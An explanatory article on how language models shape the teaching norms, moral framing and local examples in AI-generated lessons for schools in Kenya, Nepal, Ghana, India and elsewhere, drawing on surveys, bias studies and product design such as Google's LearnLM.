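# Teaching norms and values in AI-generated lessons for the Global South

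## What a lesson teaches besides its subject

Teachers in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific now use language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write lessons, and some pupils learn from a chatbot directly. A generated lesson is any lesson plan, exercise, story, explanation or tutoring reply written wholly or partly by such a model. Besides arithmetic or science, it contains assumptions about how children live, how a class should run and what counts as good conduct. Whether those assumptions suit local schools is an open question across the Global South, a loose label for the lower- and middle-income countries of these regions, whose school systems differ greatly.

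An invented lesson will serve as an illustration. A teacher in Kisumu, a city in western Kenya, asks a model for a Grade 4 lesson on division with money, and gets this:

> Brian earns 50 shillings every Saturday for tidying his bedroom. He wants a football that costs 400 shillings. How many Saturdays must he save? Pupils solve this in pairs, using a method they choose themselves, and each pair explains its answer to another pair. The teacher walks round asking "How do you know?" and does not confirm the answer until every pair has spoken. The teacher ends by saying, "Brian set his own goal and reached it without asking anyone for help. What will you save for?"

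The shillings, the football and the name Brian all fit Kisumu well enough. The bedroom and the parents who pay a child for housework may not. A pupil who shares a room with three sisters and fetches water unpaid can still divide 400 by 50 and get eight, but the household in the problem is unlike the pupil's own.

The plan also divides authority between the teacher and the pupils. Pupils choose the method and judge one another's reasoning while the teacher withholds the answer. This is a teaching norm, an expectation about how teaching should go, such as who may ask questions or who corrects mistakes. *Evidence to action* (Zelezny-Green and Gautam, 2026), a study of AI in Nepal's schools, quotes a teacher who was scared to use AI in class because the children might conclude that she did not know the material. Where pupils expect a teacher to know the answer, withholding it is harder for her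 than it seems.

Moral framing is the way a text presents some conduct, aim or social arrangement as good, bad or normal. Here, pupils learn from the closing line that reaching a goal on one's own deserves praise, and the sum presents wages for chores as normal, without comment. If Brian had put the 400 shillings towards his grandmother's medicine instead, pupils would do the same division but learn something quite different about money.

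The teacher named only a grade, a topic and money, and the model filled in the rest. These additions were defaults, which are what a model produces when the request leaves a choice open. If she had written "Brian is saving for school shoes, and I will work the first example on the board", she would have made those two choices herself.

The Kisumu plan leans towards learner-centred teaching, which builds on pupils' questions, discussion, choice and activity. In teacher-directed teaching, the teacher explains, demonstrates, questions and corrects in a set order. For example, she might work 400 ÷ 50 on the board, ask the class why the zeros cancel, set 600 ÷ 50 and 450 ÷ 90, and then go through the mistakes. Many teachers use both approaches in a single morning. The two terms describe who does what in the classroom, not how much anyone learns.

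### Lesson generators and chat tutors

A language model has learned from a very large body of text to predict which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. It writes a lesson by adding one predicted piece at a time until the plan is complete. Unless a product supplies Kenyan lesson plans, the model continues the teacher's request without any to refer to, in whatever way its training has made likely. Most products also leave some randomness in the choice of each piece, so the same request can produce a lesson that uses a bedroom one day and a market stall the next. A default is therefore a tendency across many outputs, and a single lesson is not enough to establish one.

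Companies put these models into two main kinds of school product. A lesson generator gives the teacher a document, which she can read, change or throw away before any pupil sees it. A chat tutor answers the pupil directly, usually without an adult reading its replies first, so its teaching norms affect whether each reply gives the answer, offers a hint or lets a wrong step pass. General chatbots such as ChatGPT can do either job, depending on whether a teacher or a pupil is using them. *AI Doesn't Need Perfect Classrooms* (Chukura, 2026) describes Rori, a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp that pupils in Ghana use on cheap phones. Rori has reached more than 40,000 learners and has been studied in a randomised trial. A tutor's defaults can be changed. *As Schools Embrace A.I. Tools, Skeptics Raise Concerns* (Singer, 2026) reports that researchers at the University of Tartu worked with OpenAI, the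 maker of ChatGPT, so that its service for Estonian schools would respond to pupils with questions rather than direct answers. Estonia, however, is a rich country with a national programme that could ask for such changes.

### How widely schools use them

One of the best recent surveys is from Nepal, where Zelezny-Green and Gautam found that 619 of 815 teachers (76%) surveyed between April and June 2026 had used generative AI, mostly to prepare lessons, and most were self-taught. The teachers reported their own use, and 573 of them answered online, which favours those with internet access. In Brazil, interviewers telephoned the heads of 2,404 schools between August 2025 and April 2026 for Cetic.br's *TIC Educação 2025* (2026). Of these heads, 53% used generative AI in running the school, and three-quarters of those used it to plan teaching or management activities. About 37% of schools let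 pupils use AI for learning, and 22% had written guidance. Aisyah, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding AI-in-Education Development in Teachers' Voices*, surveyed 349 Indonesian volunteers in 2025 and found that over 64% often used AI for subject content and teaching media. Lao Động's *More than 64% of Vietnamese teachers apply AI to teach* reports a similar level in Viet Nam by 2024, when the average across the rich-country systems in OECD's *Teaching for today's world* was about one teacher in three. The evidence for Africa as a whole is weaker. Daily Maverick's *Beyond the AI hype to what's really happening inside Africa's classrooms* (2025) puts use for lesson planning and content above 70% of surveyed teachers, but it is an opinion article.

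Much of this technology comes from a few companies. Singer lists an OpenAI pledge to make ChatGPT available to teachers in India's government schools, a deal covering 165,000 educators in Kazakhstan, and an agreement between El Salvador and Elon Musk's company xAI. Kinoti (2026) announced in *Empowering Educators and Learners in Sub-Saharan Africa* that Google is bringing tools built on Gemma, its family of open models, to educators in Kenya, Ghana and South Africa. A default in a widely used model can therefore spread further than one textbook author's odd assumption, appearing in lessons in Kisumu, Kathmandu and Recife in the same week.

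Teachers seldom complain about values. In Nepal, bias and culturally inappropriate outputs rarely came up when teachers talked about risk. In Indonesia, Aisyah and colleagues found that the most common complaint, from 37% of teachers, was that AI feedback was too generic. Poor fit with the curriculum came up less often. The AI's defaults may suit these teachers, or they may fix the lessons before class and think no more about it. They may also not notice assumptions they have met in textbooks all their lives. Zelezny-Green and Gautam lean towards lack of awareness as the explanation and recommend training on bias and cultural appropriateness. The number of complaints can't show which explanation is right, so someone has to examine the lessons.

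### Why "Western" and "local" are poor opposites

The parts of the Kisumu lesson are hard to sort into Western and local, because outsiders helped shape many of the curricula that now count as local. In 1835 British officials in India decided to spend public education money on teaching European literature and science in English. American administrators in the Philippines set up English-language public schools, and in 1901 they brought in hundreds of American teachers to staff them. British examination boards set exams for secondary pupils in African and Caribbean colonies, and schools taught what the exams tested.

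Aid agencies continued to influence school curricula after colonial rule ended. In the 1960s, American-funded workshops at Entebbe, in Uganda, produced mathematics textbooks for several African countries, modelled on the American "new math" reform of the time. Nepal was never a colony, but its national education commission of the 1950s worked with an American adviser. The British government paid for the 2026 survey of Nepal's teachers, which the British Council carried out with the education ministry. The survey ends with proposals for national standards on AI. The Gates Foundation is a partner in Google's African programme. Foreign involvement does not make a curriculum illegitimate, since ministries choose, adapt and reject what foreigners offer them. But a reviewer who checks an AI-generated lesson against the national syllabus, assuming the syllabus is purely local, will often be comparing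 one foreign-influenced text with another.

Teaching methods have travelled in both directions between Europe and the Global South. In the 1790s Andrew Bell, a Scottish clergyman running an orphanage in Madras, watched Indian children tracing letters in sand. He borrowed the practice for a system in which older pupils drilled younger ones, and British schools adopted it as the Madras system. A similar system spread through Latin America in the 1820s. The drill and recitation that visitors now call traditional therefore came partly from Britain, which had drawn on Indian practice. Discussion-based teaching, which visitors might call Western, owes a good deal to Paulo Freire, who developed his approach while teaching adults to read in north-eastern Brazil.

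"Local" also covers many different groups and places. Nepal alone has more than 120 languages, and Zelezny-Green and Gautam chose three regions for their fieldwork because the Kathmandu Valley, multilingual Madhesh and the hills and plains of Lumbini are such different places to teach. People don't always want what is local, either. One participant in a Nepali focus group hoped AI would make rural schooling more like urban schooling, and both more like schooling in developed countries. Objecting that a lesson is too foreign would overlook what that teacher wanted.

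### Biased compared with what?

If calling a lesson "Western" is not an adequate criticism, a critic has to say what the lesson departs from. The three possible standards are what a local teacher would write, what the official lesson plan prescribes, and what the community says it wants. Each requires different evidence, and a critic can reach opposite conclusions about the same text depending on which one they use.

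A researcher can compare generated lessons with ones that local teachers wrote for the same grade and topic. The comparison shows whether the model changes what pupils would otherwise have been taught, but not whether the teachers' lessons were better or even whether the teachers preferred them. EdTech Hub's *How Is AI Upgrading Teachers Roles in Low and Middle Income Countries* (2026) lists overcrowded classrooms and missing materials among teachers' common difficulties. A teacher with seventy pupils and nine textbooks may lecture from the front of the class because she can do little else, and a model that closely copies her lessons will also copy the limits that crowding and scarce textbooks put on them.

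The official plan is easier to work with. The curriculum authority, the public body that sets what schools teach and often approves their materials, publishes a document that anyone can check a lesson against line by line. But such documents describe the teaching a ministry wants, and actual practice may be very different. Kenya's competency-based curriculum, which the government began to pilot in 2017, favours inquiry and group work. The Kisumu plan, with its pair work and its question "How do you know?", could match the official design more closely than the lesson in the next classroom does.

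The community's wishes are the hardest standard to establish, because someone has to ask about them. Parents, pupils, teachers and elders will disagree, and the answer will depend on who is consulted. A community may also want something that slows learning or is unfair to some of its children. Still, checking a lesson against existing practice or a ministry's document cannot show whether the pupils' families endorse its values.

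The Kisumu teacher might find Brian's bedroom absurd and ask the model for a lesson like the ones her colleagues write. In this second version, also invented here, Brian helps his father sell padlocks and puts 50 shillings in the family tin each market day, while his sister Achieng cooks supper. After how many market days does the tin hold 400 shillings? The teacher works the sum on the board, the class repeats the steps aloud, and each pupil does five more alone. The lesson ends with the line "A good son helps his father in his trade, and a good daughter helps her mother in the kitchen."

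If her colleagues' own lessons look much like this, a study that compared the new version only with local teachers' lessons would report no bias. But suppose parents, pupils and elders met at the school last term and wrote down what they hoped to see: children who respect their elders and contribute to the household, a teacher who leads the explanation, and girls as well as boys who handle money. The padlock lesson meets most of these wishes but doesn't show girls handling money. The bedroom lesson also falls short, because Brian keeps every shilling, the pupils do the explaining, and there is no girl in it. Giving Achieng the stall and Brian the supper, and changing the closing line to suit, would bring the padlock lesson into line with what the meeting asked for but move it further from anything her colleagues write.

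## How training and product design produce a default lesson

The Kisumu teacher gave the model a grade, a topic and the word "money". Before that, a company had trained the model on a huge collection of text, trained it again on people's ratings of its answers, perhaps taught it some principles of good tutoring, and put it into a product with standing instructions. Each step makes some lessons more likely than others. Companies publish little about their training text or the people who rate answers, so outsiders mostly have to infer the effects of these steps by asking finished models for material and counting what it contains.

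### What the training text makes likely

The first round of training produces a base model, which only continues text. If its training text mostly shows children getting weekly money for household chores, it will be likely to continue "Brian earns 50 shillings every Saturday for" with "tidying his bedroom" rather than "minding the goats". A lesson that exists only in a Kisumu teacher's exercise book has no influence on the model because it isn't in the training text.

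English has dominated the text used to train language models. It made up about 93% of the words used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. *Toward Inclusive Educational AI* (Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found a strong American and European leaning in GPT-3's values and named the mostly English text as the likely cause. Confirming this would require retraining the model on different text, which is very expensive.

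A cheaper test is to ask models the questions that pollsters ask people. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) used ten questions from international values surveys, on trust, religion, respect for authority and the qualities children should learn, such as independence or obedience. All five OpenAI models tested, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, gave answers closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. OpenAI has since replaced these models with newer ones, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

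Building its own model may not help a country avoid the problem. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) compared Indian-built models with global ones on values and everyday customs, and found that the Indian models were no closer to Indian survey answers. An average American was a better guide to Indian values than any of the Indian models. The researchers blame a shortage of good text written by Indians rather than translated. A model can learn excellent Hindi from translated American material and pick up very little of what Hindi speakers think.

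India is only one case, and an average over more than a billion people hides much disagreement. Neither study covers the newest models of late 2026. Survey answers also may not match the lessons a model writes. A model that ranks obedience highly in a questionnaire could still write a problem that praises Brian for needing no help. But the Indian result should worry a ministry that plans to buy a national model and assumes local values will come with the local language.

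### How raters' taste for the familiar narrows the choice

A base model is awkward to use because it may continue a teacher's request with more requests. Post-training, the further training that shapes how a model answers, turns it into an assistant. In one common method, raters compare or score answers, and engineers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' judgements. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the base model.

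Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters favour familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. Psychologists have long known that people tend to like what they have seen before and to trust statements that are easy to read. If raters share these habits, they will give the more familiar of two equally good lessons a higher score.

The effect can be worked out exactly. Let p be the probability that the base model gives to an answer, and q the answer's true quality. *Verbalized Sampling* models the raters' score as q + α log p, where α is the strength of the bias. Post-training looks for the probabilities that earn the highest average score after the penalty, whose weight is β. The known solution multiplies each p by e^(score/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Since e^((α log p)/β) is the same as p^(α/β), the new probability p′ is

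> p′ ∝ p^(1 + α/β) × e^(q/β)

Without the bias, the exponent on p would be one. Any α above zero makes it larger, which favours answers that were already likely.

Suppose that a base model, when asked for a problem about saving, writes about paid chores 50% of the time, a market stall 30% and school fees 20%, and that raters think the three equally good. The quality term then cancels. If α equals β, the exponent is 2. Squaring the shares gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives about 66%, 24% and 11%. School fees fall from 20% to 11% even though raters think them as good as the other two. With an exponent of 4, school fees would fall to 2% and paid chores would rise to 87%.

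Differences in quality can offset this. If raters judged the school-fees lesson better than the others by an amount equal to β, its weight would be multiplied by about 2.7, and with an exponent of 2 its share would be 24% instead of 11%. But a rater who has never taught in Kenya may see no difference in quality between the three lessons and so choose the most familiar one. The bias favors whichever setting is most likely in the base model, regardless of culture. If that were market stalls, post-training would produce more market stalls.

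To test whether raters have this bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public collection of rated answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same request, and raters had judged them equally correct. Raters still tended to call an answer more helpful if a base model assigned it a higher probability. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. This is good evidence that raters prefer conventional answers, but weaker evidence that they are wrong to prefer them, because a conventional answer may also be clearer or better organised than an equally correct alternative. These estimates also don't give the exponent for a real lesson generator, because that exponent depends on β and on how the generator's maker collected and scaled the ratings, as well as on α.

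Other kinds of post-training may not narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) examined training on example answers, with no raters choosing between alternatives. Depending on the model and the data, the output became either less or more varied than the material it was meant to match.

### What happens to exercises and feedback

*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on teaching materials. Homogenisation is the narrowing of outputs towards a few common forms, which other researchers have also found in generated stories. Tan and colleagues tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, against 1,477 practice problems from Illustrative Mathematics, a published American school curriculum, and 3,021 comments that 61 experienced American teachers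 had written on pupils' essays. In the mathematics test, they gave each model a summary of the unit and asked for one practice problem. In the writing test, they gave it the assignment and the pupil's essay.

The models' outputs resembled one another far more than the human ones did. Word overlap was 78% higher on average, and similarity of meaning was 51% higher. To see whether names and numbers explained the difference, the researchers replaced them with blanks, so that "Jada" and "30 degrees" became placeholders. They did the same with quotations and suggested wording in the essay comments. The gap remained. They also sorted the material by what it asked pupils to do and how it addressed them:

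| Share of items | Human | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems that ask for a computation | 49% | 81% |
| Essay comments that ask for a mechanical fix | 48% | 73% |
| Essay comments that ask for more text | 18% | 28% |
| Essay comments that directly correct the writing | 25% | 56% |
| Essay comments phrased as commands | 47% | 73% |

A comment can belong to more than one category. In each row, the models produced more of what people already did often. Problems in which pupils examine someone else's reasoning made up less than 1% of the models' output, as did problems in which pupils match an equation with its graph.

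To get more variety, the researchers then asked the models for twenty answers at once, either with a probability attached to each or with an instruction to make the answers reflect different teaching values. Computation fell from 81% to 64% of problems, about halfway to the human share. But the rare kinds of task stayed rare, and much of the added variety was in wording. For example, problems that asked pupils to interpret something still made up under 5% of the total, although their vocabulary grew by 91%.

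Further training of two small models on the human examples did less to widen the range of tasks. Computing an answer or constructing something, such as a graph, still accounted for 96% of their mathematics problems. In the essay task, one form of this training led the models to include too many questions in their comments. Questions appeared in 41.5% of their comments, compared with 27% of the teachers' comments in the training data. Many were stock questions, such as "Why is this relevant?", that could apply to almost any paragraph.

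Tan and colleagues included no material from the Global South in their comparison. Their human-written mathematics problems also come from a single, carefully edited curriculum, which may be more varied than what an ordinary American teacher writes. If 80% of the exercises in a Kenyan textbook were computation, the same model output would closely match it. The study is evidence against the idea that models always emphasize discovery and discussion, since their output required more calculation and contained more commands than the American materials. But it tested only single problems and comments, and a request for a whole lesson plan could produce different patterns.

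### Who writes a tutor's principles

Some companies also train their models in how to teach. Google's LearnLM is an unusually well documented example. In *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education*, Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues (2024) describe how Google drew its first criteria for good tutoring from workshops with participants and reviews of research, then worked with teachers to turn them into behaviour that raters could score. According to *TeachLM* (2025), Google paid contractors to play students, found their conversations too noisy to train on, and relied on artificial ones made with guidance from education experts.

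Google judges its tutors on whether they get pupils actively working on the material, keep the mental load manageable, help pupils plan and reflect on their learning, stimulate curiosity, and adapt to each pupil's needs. *LearnLM* (LearnLM Team, Google, 2024) turns these five principles into 29 statements, including a few overall questions. One statement is that the tutor "does not give away answers too quickly", and another is that it guides pupils to discover their own mistakes.

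These statements express teaching norms. A tutor that works an example, sets five more and corrects the errors could do well on logical order and clarity but lose marks for giving away answers. One statement covers the opposite fault, withholding information unproductively. None of the 29 covers whether an example fits the pupil's surroundings or what conduct it praises, so a tutor would lose no marks for using Brian's bedroom.

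The raters had advanced degrees and at least two years' experience as tutors. Some played pupils in 49 scripted situations, and others read and scored the conversations. Google gives two different counts for each group (186 and 168 role-players, 248 and 228 readers) and doesn't say which countries the raters came from. The readers preferred LearnLM to the ordinary Gemini model it was built on, but the role-players had no clear preference.

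The LearnLM Team found the same split in its next round of tests, reported in *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025). Google consulted outside teaching specialists on a 25-item version of the criteria and recruited 189 educators to play pupils and 206 to judge. The role-players rated Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o equally on how much they helped with their learning goal, while the judges clearly favoured Gemini. One role-player wrote of ChatGPT, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but thought it a poor tutor. The experiment measured how well the tutors met professional educators' idea of good teaching. The judges may well be right about what helps pupils learn, but no schoolchildren took part in the conversations. Schools in Ghana contributed 2,000 pupils' written answers, but Google used these to test how accurately models could mark work, not whether the tutoring suited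 Ghanaian classrooms.

Google's LearnLM Team concluded that ideal tutoring was too hard to define across ages, subjects and cultures, and that teachers or developers should specify what they want. It therefore trained the model on conversations that each began with different teaching instructions, and had raters reward answers that followed them. It also acknowledged that it needed to consult a wider range of people before it could call its criteria appropriate for all learners. A Kenyan company could in principle instruct the model to demonstrate before asking questions, but Google would still use its own five principles to judge which model is the better tutor.

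These principles now extend well beyond a specialist product. LearnLM has been part of the main Gemini models since version 2.5, according to Google's *LearnLM* page, and Google (2026) lists the same five principles in slides about its classroom tools. A teacher who has never heard of LearnLM may therefore be using a model shaped partly by its criteria.

### The system prompt and the teacher's request

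Before the teacher types anything, the product's maker has usually given the model a system prompt, standing instructions that the teacher doesn't normally see. One that Google used in its tests told a programming tutor to be brief and encouraging and to guide students without giving them the code, and warned that it would be dismissed if it gave too much away. Google trains Gemini to put such instructions ahead of anything the user writes later. If a lesson generator's prompt calls for group work, a teacher who asks for silent practice may not get it. Because of this ranking, a company in Nairobi can also change the default for all its schools by rewriting a paragraph of its system prompt.

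Other design choices appear as buttons or modes. Google's *AI and learning* describes Guided Learning, a Gemini option that helps people work towards an answer instead of giving it to them. In November 2026, *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026) announced that Google was bringing it to Search and Google Classroom. Two pupils who ask Google's AI the same question can therefore encounter different teaching norms, depending on which mode they or their school have chosen.

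Mushtaq and colleagues tested how far instructions can change the cultural content of a model's answers. They asked several models questions on eight groups of educational topics, counted references to Western, Eastern, Islamic, African, Latin American and other perspectives, and scored how evenly the references were spread. Without instructions about culture, the score was 3.25%, which means the answers drew overwhelmingly on a few perspectives. The researchers then tried a system prompt that asked for a balance of cultures. They also had several models each answer from one culture's viewpoint and another model combine the answers, which scored 98%.

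The change is large, but the researchers designed the system to produce exactly what the score measured. Equal coverage also doesn't guarantee a good fit. A Grade 4 class in Kisumu has little use for a division lesson that gives equal attention to six civilisations. The experiment does show that a model's usual answer can be very different from what it can produce when asked.

The wording of a teacher's request can have a similar but smaller effect. When Tao and colleagues told the later OpenAI models to answer as a person from a particular country, the answers moved closer to that country's survey results for 71% to 81% of the countries and territories tested. Naming the country didn't help for the rest. Even where it helps, it leaves most of the lesson unspecified. A teacher who also specified the setting, the order of speaking, the way to correct mistakes and the closing line would have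 written most of the lesson plan herself.

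## Names, places and examples in generated lessons

Names and settings are the easiest of a model's defaults to see. Whether they need changing depends partly on how they affect the pupil. Before a girl in Kisumu can divide 400 by 50 in a word problem, she has to work out who has the money, where it comes from and what it is for. If she has never heard of parents paying a child to tidy a bedroom, working this out leaves her less attention for the division. She may also feel that the problem was written for other children. *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (Suchdev and Lovato, 2026) gives both effects as reasons for adapting word problems and cites research on each.

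In Ghana, Ntumi and colleagues (2026) gave 160 pupils mathematical word problems. Pupils whose problems had culturally familiar settings scored 7.21 on average, while those whose problems had unfamiliar settings scored 5.83. The gap is nearly nine-tenths of a standard deviation, which is very large for an education study. Pupils with stronger language skills gained the most. The study was a quasi-experiment, which usually means that pupils were not randomly assigned to groups, so the groups may have differed from the start. Many textbook problems also fall somewhere between the familiar and the unfamiliar, and the gain for those would be smaller. It is also unclear from the scores whether pupils learned more mathematics from the familiar problems or only found them easier to solve.

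KNUST, a university in Kumasi, Ghana, reports that pupils attended school more regularly when teachers used local songs, languages, names and examples. Attendance improved more in rural communities, where pupils more often share a language and customs. The teachers changed several things at once, so it is hard to say how much the names and examples contributed.

An example can be familiar without being local. *The Role of Situational Interest in Personalized Learning* describes an experiment in which matching mathematics problems to secondary pupils' interests outside school raised both their interest and their exam results. A boy in Kisumu who follows Arsenal may take an interest in a problem about the English league table sooner than in one about a dance from another part of Kenya. Local settings also have limits. A research review, *Mathematics anxiety*, cites a study of Brazilian child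 street traders whose methods and results differed markedly between a market and a school, although the arithmetic was similar. A printed problem about a market stall is still a school problem, so pupils may not solve it as they would at a real stall.

### Foreign, generic and wrong examples

An example in a lesson can be unsuitable in three ways. A foreign example depends on something the pupils don't know, such as Thanksgiving or pocket money for chores. A generic example could take place anywhere ("A person saves the same amount every week"), so it is easy to follow but gives pupils little to picture. A wrong or stereotyped local example is set in the right country but gets a custom wrong or shows its people in one narrow way.

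Adding "set this in Kenya" to a request will usually remove foreign and generic examples, but it may bring in stereotypes. Foreign examples are sometimes useful. A lesson on glaciers needs examples from places that have them, and pupils whose exams contain unfamiliar settings need some practice with them. A generic example may be the fairest choice for a class with several religions. Wrong local examples have no such justification, and they are the hardest of these faults for an outsider to notice.

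### Locally relevant answers in Nepal

Acharya, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Pedagogical Readiness of Large Language Models as AI Tutors*, took science and mathematics questions for Grades 5 to 10 from Nepal's approved textbooks and put them to four models. People who knew the curriculum marked each answer pass or fail on seven measures: whether it did what the question asked, got the facts right, explained them clearly, used a locally relevant example, held a pupil's interest, avoided harmful content and reached the right solution. These are the pass rates for three of the measures:

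| Model | Locally relevant | Clear | Correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 90.9% | 98.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 95.0% | 90.6% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 90.3% | 90.1% | 97.5% |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 80.1% | 77.5% | 95.1% |

The weakest result was Kimi K2's in Grade 5 mathematics, where only 61.3% of its answers passed for relevance. Qwen3 and Kimi K2 come from companies in China, which borders Nepal, but this gave them no advantage over the American models.

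Some of the questions already named a Nepali setting, which helps explain why the American chatbots scored higher than readers might expect. One is about photosynthesis in plants of the Terai, Nepal's southern plains, and another is about interest on a loan of 50,000 Nepali rupees. An answer that kept to such a question would probably pass.

The marking rules pushed the scores the other way, because generic examples failed along with Western ones. An answer that explained fractions with a plain circle would count against a model just as much as one that used US dollars. Acharya and colleagues say that nearly four in ten of Kimi K2's Grade 5 mathematics explanations used alienating or confusing cultural references. Their measure can't support this claim, because some of those explanations may only have been generic.

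A pass doesn't guarantee a good example either. A model that put momos, the dumplings sold all over Kathmandu, into every answer could score 100%. The study also describes snow as irrelevant to a Nepali pupil, which is reasonable in the Terai but not in the high Himalaya. All the answers passed on harmful content, a measure that includes bias, but a yes-or-no question about harm probably wouldn't pick up a mild stereotype.

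The paper doesn't give the number of questions, the number of markers or how often the markers agreed. Kimi K2's lowest score, 0.6129 in Grade 5 mathematics, matches 19 passes out of 31. If the score is based on 31 answers, the true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere between 44% and 76%. The paper also recommends repeating the test in Nepali, so the results may not hold for pupils who learn in that language.

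All four models did worse on clarity than on relevance. GPT-4o's answers were about four times as likely to be unclear as to lack a local example, so a ministry that only localised the model's examples would leave the more common problem unsolved.

Evidence on newer models is thin. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) includes one of them, Google's Gemma-4-31B, in a test of whether chatbots reply suitably to children. The researchers told each model the child's age range and country, such as "aged 7–11 in India". A language model then scored the replies against general child-safety rules and cultural rules for that country. Gemma-4-31B and several other models did well, but every model scored highest for Nigeria, and most scored lowest for Pakistan and India. The Nigerian rules may have been easier to satisfy. The test is only indirect evidence about lessons, because it also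 covered matters such as which trusted adult a child should turn to.

### When the local detail is wrong

Suchdev and Lovato looked more closely at what models do when a teacher asks for local examples. They gave Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 60 English word problems, many of them full of American details. The prompt told each model it was a primary-school mathematics teacher in a named country and asked it to translate the problem and adapt it to the pupils' culture. The seven target languages were Urdu and Sindhi for pupils in Pakistan, Punjabi, Hindi and Bengali for pupils in India, and Italian and Sicilian for pupils in Italy. They then traced 6,489 names, foods, currencies and other details from the English problems into the 1,260 translations.

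In the Urdu and Sindhi versions of one problem, the models changed an Easter egg hunt to an egg search competition on Eid. They replaced the holiday with a Muslim one but kept the game, which is not part of Eid. Someone reading quickly would think the problem had been adapted, but a child in Karachi would find it very odd.

Another of the study's examples, the currency in Bengali problems for pupils in India, is uncertain. The models gave the currency as taka in 77 of 101 cases, which Suchdev and Lovato count as a mistake because the taka is the currency of Bangladesh. But Bengali speakers in India also call the rupee a taka, and Indian banknotes use the word in their Bengali text, so many of the 77 may be correct, unless the models also used Bangladesh's currency sign. Neither of the people who coded the data knew Bengali, although they consulted colleagues about doubtful cases. The translation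 that replaced a Western song with Bangladesh's national anthem is a clearer mistake. Deciding whether a local detail is wrong, in research as well as in generated lessons, takes someone who knows the place and the language.

The three models made the same kind of change, such as replacing a name, in 62.5% of cases, but chose the same replacement in only 33.5%. A school that switches to another company's model will therefore change many of the people and places in its exercises, perhaps without noticing.

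Each model also used a narrower range of names than the English originals did. Suchdev and Lovato measured variety in bits, where losing one bit is like halving the number of equally common names. Personal names lost 2.64 bits on average, which would reduce 32 equally common names to the equivalent of about five. Some narrowing is natural, since many people wrote the English problems and a single model wrote each set of translations. Variety in money also fell sharply in the Pakistani languages, which is desirable because pupils in Pakistan use only rupees. But Indian and Pakistani names often indicate religion or region, so it matters whose names remain on a short list. India's national textbook council has already used AI to translate its books for Grades 1 and 2 into 22 languages, so the names a model uses most could appear in a great many classrooms.

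A model can get names and places right and still produce a stereotype. In *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) asked four chatbots to complete two story openings for each of twelve names found in South Africa. In one opening the character gets out of bed, and in the other they collect a school-leaving certificate. Nompilo Tshuma, the second author's own name, produced a character in a poor area whose family had made sacrifices for her. Schalk, an Afrikaner man's name, produced a character with a plan, a bursary and an engineering society to join. These two names differ in gender as well as race, but across all twelve names the researchers report more hardship for Black characters and more control over events for white ones.

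The study covers only 96 stories and presents its findings as suggestive, but it illustrates why this fault is so hard to catch. Many South African families are poor and do make sacrifices for their children, so a teacher who asked for one story about Nompilo might find it realistic. She would have to compare it with Schalk's story to see the stereotype.

### A computing lesson in Dagbani

Some tools ask the teacher for local details before they write a lesson. *Human Experts’ Evaluation of Generative AI for Contextualizing STEAM Education* (Nyaaba, Nabang and colleagues, 2025) tested one of them, the Culturally Responsive Lesson Planner, which is a customised version of ChatGPT. (STEAM stands for science, technology, engineering, arts and mathematics.) Four specialists who knew Ghana's schools each chose an official lesson plan, used the planner to generate their own version, and compared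 the two.

The computing lesson, for the first year of junior high school, covers three principles of information security: confidentiality, integrity and availability. In the official plan, pupils discuss and describe the principles in English, using general pictures and videos. The generated plan opens in a mixture of English and Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana. The teacher asks whether pupils have ever seen someone share their PIN for mobile money, a way of paying by phone, and then explains each principle with a Dagbani phrase and an everyday case. A PIN should stay private, a report card should keep the marks the teacher wrote, and hospital records should be available when a doctor needs them.

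Pupils next form groups of five and decide which principle failed in each of three incidents. A boy shares his school login with a friend, someone changes grades on the school portal, and the attendance file is locked in the headteacher's drawer.

The drawer is a very good example of availability because pupils who may not have a computer can understand it. It also fits the concept exactly, because the file is private and unaltered but nobody can use it. The mobile money PIN works well too, since pupils can easily see what would happen if a stranger learned it. The portal is a weaker example because many schools don't have one.

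The Dagbani is more doubtful. One of the opening questions includes "confidentiali", which appears to be "confidentiality" cut short. One specialist wrote of the planner's local-language text that "Most of the translations are not accurate", although the paper doesn't say which lessons this referred to. If the comment applies to the phrases that define the three principles, the errors are in text that was meant to make the lesson easier, and a teacher who doesn't read Dagbani couldn't correct them. Another specialist noted that some pupils would not understand the local language at all.

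The specialists scored the generated lessons on 25 items in five groups. Teacher agency (how freely a teacher can adapt and revise the plan) had the highest average, at 3.6. Contextual relevance averaged 3.4, while bias awareness and language both averaged 3.05. Cultural representation was lowest at 2.25, and in mathematics it was only 1.2. Some items had little to do with accuracy. The computing lesson received the top mark of 4 for translation and multilingual support because it included Dagbani, even though the Dagbani was faulty and scored 2 for syntax.

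The paper describes a scoring scale from 0 to 3, but many of the scores in its table are 4. A conference summary of the study, *Human Experts’ Evaluation of Generative AI’s Potential to Contextualize STEAM Education*, mentions a five-point scale and gives teacher agency an average of 4.60. A scale from 0 to 4 would fit the table but not the 4.60 average. Teacher agency ranks first in both versions, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the averages.

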